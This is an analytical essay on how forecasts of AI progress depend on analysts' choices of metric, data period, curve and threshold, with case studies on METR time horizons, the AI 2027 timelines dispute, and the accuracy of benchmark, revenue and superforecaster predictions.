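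A forecaster of AI progress chooses a metric, a start date for the data, the models to include, the shape of the curve and the threshold, usually after seeing the chart. If each choice has three defensible options, the same data allow 3⁵ = 243 forecasts. If the forecaster publishes only one, with a margin of error based on the scatter around its fitted line, that margin doesn't include how much the 243 forecasts differ from each other.

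### Twelve forecasts from February 2026

Three choices are enough to produce a wide range of forecasts. The starting horizon could be METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or either end of its 95% interval, 5.3 or 66 hours. The doubling time could be the 7 months of METR's original study or the 3.6 months of its November 2026 update. Nobody had the 3.6-month figure in February, but METR's January data already gave doubling times from 89 to 196 days, depending on the period, so a forecaster could have defended a similar figure. The threshold could be a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). The table shows how many months after February 2026 the trend reaches each threshold.

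| Starting horizon | Working month, doubling every 3.6 months | Working month, doubling every 7 | Working year, doubling every 3.6 | Working year, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 18 | 35 | 31 | 60 |
| 12 hours | 14 | 27 | 27 | 52 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 | 18 | 34 |

The dates run from July 2026 to February 2031. They are not equally likely, since 5.3 and 66 hours are the ends of an interval, and some combinations of horizon and doubling time are hard to reconcile. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 66 hours, the horizon had grown more than tenfold in the two and a half months since Opus 4.5, which would be poor evidence for a doubling time as long as seven months. The two earliest dates have also passed, and METR's November measurements put the horizons of recent models at about a working week.

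Two forecasters can also get the same date from different growth rates and thresholds. Starting from 12 hours, a forecaster who expects slow growth and sets the threshold at a working month gets May 2028, and so does one who expects fast growth and sets the threshold at a working year.

### Which models, and since when

The choice of period used to estimate the trend can alone move a forecast date by more than a year. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record. GPT-5, then the newest model, had a horizon of 138 minutes. From there, the horizon would reach one working month in November 2027 at the 2025 rate, in September 2028 at the 2024 rate and in February 2029 at the long-run rate.

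There is a good argument for each period. The latest models reflect how companies train AI now, while the longer record has more data and is less sensitive to one unusual release. A forecaster who already expects AI to speed up will probably find the first argument more convincing, and may not notice that they made a choice.

The forecast also depends on which models are included. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR adds models to its chart mainly when it expects them to advance the frontier. The post also argues that METR's logistic curve makes exponential growth almost inevitable, because solving one more long task is enough to keep a new model on the line. A commenter replied that many other curves give the same exponential trend.

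The reply is right that the logistic curve isn't responsible. But where long tasks are scarce, one extra success can raise the time horizon a lot, so the size of each increase depends partly on how METR spaced its tasks. The spacing alone doesn't guarantee a steady trend, because models would also have to keep solving extra tasks at a steady rate.

Changing the definition of a time horizon has a larger effect. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR timed. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months (about 80-fold growth in a year), while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period (3.4-fold growth in a year). The post estimates that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027.

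Human-level reliability is a more natural threshold than an arbitrary 50%. But the people METR timed often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. This makes humans look less reliable than they are, so the forecast date for AI matching them is earlier.

### Four curves through the same points

Even with the metric, tasks and models fixed, forecasters still have to choose a curve. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tests four of them on version 1.1 of METR's data. It uses item response theory, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and then fits four shapes to the growth of ability over time:

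- a straight line, which means exponential growth in hours;
- a quadratic, which steepens steadily;
- a power law, which can bend either way;
- an S-curve with a ceiling.

All four fit about equally well, differing by at most about six points on a standard score for predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts are much further apart. The last two columns of the table use a threshold of 125 years, which the essay connects with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

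| Curve | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The average dates for reaching a one-month horizon are ten months apart, and those for reaching 125 years are 31 months apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. The essay also fits a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely differed from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

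Adding older data did not settle the question. A METR researcher noted in the comments that the record goes back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit all of it best. When the essay's author included the older models, the scores differed by at most about three points. The longer record has a kink that none of the four smooth curves handles well. The author did not try a line with a bend. Epoch AI later compared several curves and found that separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best.

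The essay's other claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80% success about tenfold, is weaker. It depends on whether 80% means the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a random task of that length. The horizon is much shorter under the second definition, because the hardest tasks lower the average rate more than the easy ones raise it. For the newest model in the essay's first version, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon was about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author had assumed METR used the first definition, and accepted in the comments that this was wrong.

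A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the essay found horizons shorter than METR's. Both were careful analyses of much the same data. The statistician suspected that the results differed because the essay included tasks that nobody had timed when it measured how much difficulty varies. In the essay's straight-line forecast, switching from the first definition to the second delays the 125-year date by 20 months.

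### What goes into a single horizon

Each model's horizon depends on several choices made in the analysis, though forecasters usually take it as given. In March 2026 METR published a note on how much these choices matter, prompted partly by a mistake it had just corrected. Its method had used regularization, which penalized steep curves and so made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so growth looked a little faster than it was. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast by one to two months.

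The curve is also sensitive to very easy tasks. METR's formula assumes that a strong model almost never fails them, so a few failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the success curve. For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Most of the alternatives shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the 80% one.

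Leaving out the tasks METR has published made a larger difference. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems that the model had done very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

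Errors in the human times also matter. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated times therefore probably include many that METR has overestimated. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to a dataset with no noise. It considers the result very uncertain.

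| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Even the lowest of these is just inside METR's confidence interval. Starting from it instead of 12 hours would make a forecast date about four months later at the faster doubling time and eight months later at the slower one.

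The noise adjustment also slows the recent trend, because METR found that noise made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Between GPT-5, at 214 minutes in METR's January data, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubles every 3.4 months. Using the adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubles every 5.5 months. Two models are too few to forecast from, but a trend fitted only to recent models would shift in the same direction. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of two either way.

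The long-run trend is less fragile. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. Doing so widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% and can move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it changes the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. A 10% change in the doubling time would move the latest of the twelve forecasts by six months.

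Some corrections also change time horizons in opposite directions. Counting people's failed attempts lengthens them, while METR's noise adjustment shortened Opus 4.6's by about a third.

ErnestScribbler changed only the treatment of human times and kept the same tasks, period and straight-line fit. The stable doubling time is therefore a reason to worry less about METR's measurements of human times, but not about those other choices.

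### The dispute over AI 2027

A forecast with many adjustable inputs involves more choices that can change the result than METR's chart does. The model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project later replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

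The most important disagreement concerned a curve that received 40–45% of the weight in the original model. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings add up to a finite time:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. titotal objected that a model starting at a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one starting at 15 minutes. The group replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what the AI can already do. That adjustment makes the curve coherent, but the date still depends heavily on the 10%. At 8% the horizon would become infinite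 after 56 months, and at 15% after 30. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10%, but an update in mid-2025 added a range.

titotal also found little reason to expect this kind of curve. One of the group's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and the group withdrew the argument. The group also agreed that the faster growth of 2024–2025 was weak evidence. It now relies on two arguments. The first is that it expects horizons to become infinite eventually. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a thousand-year task should need little extra skill for a two-thousand-year one.

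In the comments, titotal asked what would cause such jumps. On the group's curve, the horizon would at one point go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, too short a time to add much computing power, data or staff. The group's arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upward, but they don't establish that it does so within the range that decides the forecast.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, later tried to reduce his bias by estimating how hard successive doublings would be without knowing how his answers would bear on the curve. His estimates implied that the model's curve rose too quickly at short horizons compared with long ones. The group found no better curve that was equally simple, so it kept the original but changed the central value from 10% to 8%.

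Running the model backwards exposed a bug. The model assumed that AI already made research 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it several times as fast (8.5 times in Lifland's version). When titotal extended this into the past, AI research in 2022 came out at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI. The group found that the code interpolated the whole speed-up, when it should have interpolated only the part above 1, as the group's later uplift forecasts do. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months.

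After the fix, the curve with a shrinking doubling time matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest models worse. The group says the good match was partly luck, since it had not run this check before publishing. It also gives the oldest models little weight, because METR measured them on a different kind of task. That is defensible, but it is another choice that can change the forecast, and it discounts the models that would be the strongest evidence against a steep recent curve.

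The model's second method started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The group's write-up described an S-curve fitted to AI scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it. Each forecaster had instead entered a date by judgment. The group defended such adjustments and pointed out that the write-up listed the forecasters' numbers, but agreed to make this clearer. The group had also assumed a maximum score of 2.0, while titotal's own fit put the maximum close to the scores AI had already reached. The group was right to reject that fit, since reference solutions scored about twice as high, but its own maximum also came from judgment. It has since dropped RE-Bench from its model.

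A widely shared graph that showed past AI models close to a steep curve caused a separate argument. The forecasting model had not produced that curve, and the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Team members had cited new results near the curve as weak support for their forecast. The team apologised and reported that it had since also found a bug in the curve. It added that the forecasting model's real central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support. That may be true, but comparing results with a curve drawn separately from the model does not test the model.

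Finally, titotal thought the model was far too complicated for about 11 data points. The group replied that with a simpler model it would have to account for the same factors by intuition, and that writing them down is more transparent. To illustrate the problem, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. The two columns of dates use the thresholds chosen by the model's two main forecasters, which are an 80% time horizon of 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic and 10 years for Lifland.

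| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradually steepening, fitted to all data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling at 10 hours | Never | Never |

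None of these is titotal's own forecast. The group agreed with the point and said the section would have fit well on the group's own blog. The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder.

The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Their corrections, along with a few smaller ones by the group, moved the time horizon method's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The median moved 27 months without new data about AI, which shows how little the original could be trusted. The shift does not make an early date implausible, since 30% is still a large probability for such an event.

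Neither side accused the other of inventing numbers, but a commenter suggested that the forecasters had tuned the inputs to match their intuitions. Lifland replied that he had tried not to, but "of course probably implicitly did to some extent". Gelman and Loken's argument implies that even careful people will do this.

### Publishing the forecasts not chosen

One remedy is to show every reasonable forecast. The forecaster lists the options that an informed critic would accept for each choice, runs every combination and publishes all the resulting dates. Statisticians call this a multiverse or specification-curve analysis.

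Published work on AI has done parts of this. METR's March note compares 11 alternatives for one choice, and the four-curve essay covers another. The *AI 2027* model appeared with three sets of inputs, including one from the forecasting company FutureSearch that gave a median of 2032. But each of these varies only some of the choices, and the range grows quickly when several vary together, as the twelve forecasts from February 2026 show. Such a set is also not a probability distribution, because adding ten more versions of a fast curve would make the average date earlier without making fast progress more likely.

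Forecasters can also write down, before new results arrive, who will measure the metric, which tasks will be used, which curve they will extend and what threshold counts. Cotra did part of this by forecasting METR's own metric, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to contain all three numbers, so even a forecast that left no room for later adjustment would be hard to judge against it.

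A registered plan also has to cover what happens if the test changes, as METR's test did in January 2026. Keeping one simple method for years helps, because it leaves less room for choices made after the fact. METR kept its two-parameter curve for a different reason. In a note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) explains that it wanted the method to be easy to understand, and that the 80% horizon had begun as "kind of an afterthought".

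In the work described here, AI researchers have used held-out data more fully than any other remedy. For each curve in its March note, METR removed one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. A version that gives all models the same slope predicted them best. It implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested its flexible curve in a similar way.

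Holding out tasks only tests how well a method measures models that already exist. Testing a forecast requires holding out later models, as Epoch AI did when it compared curves. Even that test cannot show which curve is right at a horizon of 125 years, because the curves differ clearly only well beyond the data. In the four-curve analysis, the intervals for a one-month horizon still overlap in 2028.

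Open data and code let other people test the choices that a forecaster did not make. Outsiders found the *AI 2027* bug because they could read the code and run the model backwards. METR publishes enough for others to reanalyse its horizons, but the four-curve essay had only an average human time for each task and warned that its intervals were too narrow as a result. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check whether more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which could have distorted the doubling time.

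## Which quantities have been forecast well

Forecasters can eventually use new data to distinguish between curves that fit the past equally well. By late 2026, enough forecasts of AI progress had come due to compare how well some of the metrics had been forecast. Backtests give similar evidence sooner. The forecaster fits a method to early data, uses it to predict later data that are already known, and measures the error.

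### Time or effort on the horizontal axis

The broadest backtest of trend extrapolation comes from outside AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted six proposed laws to the data up to that year and predicted later costs.

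In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. AI forecasters face a similar choice between extrapolating against time and against training compute, and choosing compute is much like using Wright's law.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose cumulative production grows 20% a year and cost falls 10% a year. Production then doubles every 3.8 years, and cost falls 33% per doubling. Both laws fit this history, and they give the same forecast as long as production keeps growing 20% a year. If that growth slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict that cost falls about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

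Annual production rarely fell much in these data, so they provide little evidence about which law holds when growth changes sharply. AI forecasters have the same problem, since compute and time horizons both grew steadily until 2025. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight lead for Wright's law. In the vast majority of cases, both laws erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement should add little confidence to a forecast.

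A law that combined time and cumulative production did much worse. It fitted past data well, but its predictions were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. This is a reason to be wary of adding variables to a model when data points are few, as they are for frontier AI.

The difference in forecast error between technologies was about ten times larger than the difference between the laws. Errors also grew as forecasts looked further ahead. Using data ending in 2009, the researchers predicted that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Forecasting ten years further ahead widened the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of about 27.

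Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the rescaled errors of Moore's law forecasts for 53 technologies follow a common distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate the margin of error for one technology from the errors for the others. AI forecasters can't easily do this, because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data in an unchanged unit, and few AI benchmarks stay informative for that long. The price of compute is more like the technologies in these studies, and Cotra's 2020 model got it nearly right.

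### Benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two use an S-curve to predict the score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve.

One general measure was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the best models in the next one. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

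| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods both predicted a general measure from release date, then predicted scores from that measure. This supports combining benchmarks and suggests that release date is at least as good a horizontal axis as compute. Dates have this advantage only for the best models. When the researchers predicted the scores of all 38 models directly, the error was 14.6 points from release date and 10.2 from compute. Developers release weak models all the time, so release date alone is a poor predictor of an ordinary model's score, whereas a frontier model's release date reflects both the compute and the algorithms of its time.

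The researchers then used release dates and Elo to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents. They chose Elo over PC-1 because nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating. They made separate forecasts for a simple setup and for the best available tools and prompts, since the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup and 62.2% with the best tools and prompts.

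The forecast for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 was 87% with the best setup and 54% with the simple one. The actual record was 80.9%, six points below the higher forecast. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April, so the date was almost exactly right. However, the score had been almost flat for months before it jumped, and leaked answers may have contributed to the jump.

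For a comparison with human judgment, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The table's starting scores are from the end of 2024 and include OpenAI's o3 where it had set a record.

| Benchmark | Start | Fitted curves | Median forecaster | Outcome |
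|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | | 40% | 40.7% |

The curves and the people's forecasts had similar errors on the first two tests. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts, the people's forecasts were far more accurate. The curve for that test used only results from METR, which had put little effort into tools and prompts. It reached expert level in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The outcome fell inside that interval, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the interval spans almost eight years.

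Some forecasters underestimated Cybench scores because they reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of from its trend. Others did so because they thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Still, the survey is good evidence that people who follow AI closely can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points.

A larger panel did worse at forecasting the following year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's article *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted AI scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming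 test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

A reader pointed out that this result came from only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. With so few problems, one lucky solution adds almost seven percentage points. The forecast error is still too large to blame on luck, since the forecast for five years ahead came true within weeks.

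*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives an even higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Todd had joined the panel that August and predicted 23% for the end of 2026, well above every group's average. On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

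Todd blames this partly on thinking in percentage points, but switching to logits would not have been enough. In December 2024, o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and a year later the record was 40.7%. A straight line in logits from 24% through 40.7% reaches only about 55% by September 2026. If the line starts from the 2% record, set a few days before o3's result, it reaches about 90%. The forecast therefore depended on whether the forecaster included o3's jump in the trend or started the line after it.

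### Time horizons and the ECI

LEAP's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute reports them in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

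On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd writes that most people expected 3 hours and that AI reached that in April, when Anthropic announced the model. This is right for the public's median, but the experts' median was 18 minutes above METR's figure and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original study. The experts' median forecast was therefore close to the long-run trend, when METR's data already showed much faster growth. Their longer forecast was slower than even the old trend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, but if it doubled every seven months, the horizon would reach that length around September 2027.

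METR's November update suggests that recent models may already have an 80% horizon of 8 hours. METR estimated their 50% horizon at about a working week, and 80% horizons are typically a fifth as long. If that ratio holds on the new tasks, the experts' date was more than three years too late. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

Cotra made one of the few dated forecasts of the 50% horizon. In January 2026, when the record was just under 5 hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might have been faster.

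By March, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered January's forecast of 24 hours far too low. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure horizons that long. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require doubling every 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months that METR found in November. METR's newest measurements, at about 40 working hours, were still well short of 100. January's forecast was too slow. The March revision was right about the growth rate, though it may prove somewhat too fast.

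Cotra also predicted an ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026. The record at the time of the forecast was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so the prediction almost exactly continued the existing trend. The record reached 174 in November, a rise of 20 points instead of the expected 15, or about a third more. The time horizon also rose about a third more than Cotra had expected, if the rise is measured in doublings. It went from under 5 hours to 40, which is 3.1 doublings, while a rise to the predicted 24 hours would have been 2.3.

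This match is approximate, because Epoch AI refits the index and METR changed its tasks, but it explains why a good forecast can look bad when measured in hours. Cotra's ECI forecast was only 3% below the actual score, while the time horizon forecast was 40% too low, although both errors amounted to the same few months of progress. Comparing metrics by percentage error would favour whichever metric changes least in percentage terms over the same period. It is fairer to compare how many months early or late each forecast was.

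### Revenue

Forecasters have underestimated revenue more consistently than benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, had predicted about $17 billion.

Part of the error came from a starting value that was too low. The survey gave revenue for the end of 2024 as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting value by two or three. Tripling the correct value would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error came from the growth rate.

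The forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the total at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Cotra had forecast $110 billion for December, including xAI, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion.

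Todd's own median, $225 billion, is so far the only revenue forecast in this group that might prove too high. Revenue would reach it if it kept growing for the rest of the year at about the rate of the first seven or eight months.

Simple extrapolation would have done better than the superforecasters. Applying 2025's growth rate to the $30 billion at the start of 2026 gives about $140 billion for the end of the year. In a comment under the April forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues, someone who was apparently a member of the group extended each company's trend separately and got $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but found it hard to imagine Anthropic so far ahead because it had less computing power. By the end of July, Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion, well over half of the combined total.

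Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted which company would lead, even though the objection to doing so was sensible. But three years of revenue from two companies is a short record, and growth this fast has to slow eventually.

Forecasts of AI's other effects on the outside world do not show this bias. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. In the AI Digest survey, they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

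### Grading a whole scenario

The scenario *AI 2027* made predictions about many metrics at once, and the AI Futures Project grades each by its pace. A pace of 65% means that progress which takes 6.5 months in the scenario takes 10 months in reality. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%, but the individual results varied widely:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, or 2.5 of the predicted 13 points.
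- The leading company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- Total compute was mostly on pace, but probably no company had carried out a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve in the widely shared graph. A vague or mistaken prediction can therefore look accurate or inaccurate after the fact, depending on the comparison. Revenue later moved well ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario projected revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year.

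The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. For example, if five benchmark predictions run at 90% of the expected pace and one prediction about public attention shows no progress, weighting the two categories equally gives 45%, while averaging all six predictions gives 75% and their median is 90%.

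| Way of averaging | Pace |
|---|---|
| Average of the two categories | 45% |
| Average of the six predictions | 75% |
| Median of the six predictions | 90% |

Averaging by category keeps benchmarks from dominating the score of a scenario that makes many benchmark predictions, but it also gives a single odd survey question as much weight as all the benchmarks together. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average, which is a reasonable choice, though it makes the scenario look less accurate than the alternative does.

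By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. New data explain part of the rise, since a preliminary analysis in July had already given 75%. But the group also removed old predictions from the sample, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had been among the slowest relative to the predictions, so dropping it would raise the average even without new progress. Removing predictions whose dates have long passed can be justified when estimating the current pace, but they should be kept when judging the scenario's accuracy.

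The grade for uplift was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. Such a revision can put a scenario behind its predicted pace even if AI improves exactly as fast as predicted.

### What a good forecasting record is worth

These forecasts give fewer independent results than their number suggests, because most came due between late 2025 and late 2026, after reasoning models had sped up progress on several metrics at once. Anyone who underestimated that change was likely to be too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts were halfway between the old rate and the new one. That compromise was sensible and would have looked good if growth had returned to its old rate.

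OpenAI's 2018 compute trend shows the opposite risk. Growth had just sped up then too, and forecasts that extended the new rate were soon far too high. Two cases are too few to say how often a recent acceleration lasts.

An older tournament, held in 2022, covers a longer period and more subjects. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of those questions now have known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI questions, and experts gave 24.6%. For one of those outcomes, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing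 carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

Individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to show an advantage over the algorithm. This supports starting from a trend line, though the comparison favored the algorithm because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

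Many of the results for 2025 and 2026 also come from people grading themselves. Cotra's forecasts are easy to check because they name a date, a number and an outside source for the result. Todd's predictions from March 2025 were informal, and the verdict that about three were on track and three or four too slow rests partly on Todd's own judgment. All these forecasters report their own misses, which makes their accounts more credible, but others who did badly may never have published a scorecard.

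An accurate forecast of a metric is also weak evidence about the target the metric stands for. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, but its tasks are much cleaner than real AI research, and a high score does not show that AI can automate that research. In the same survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The 2022 tournament found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

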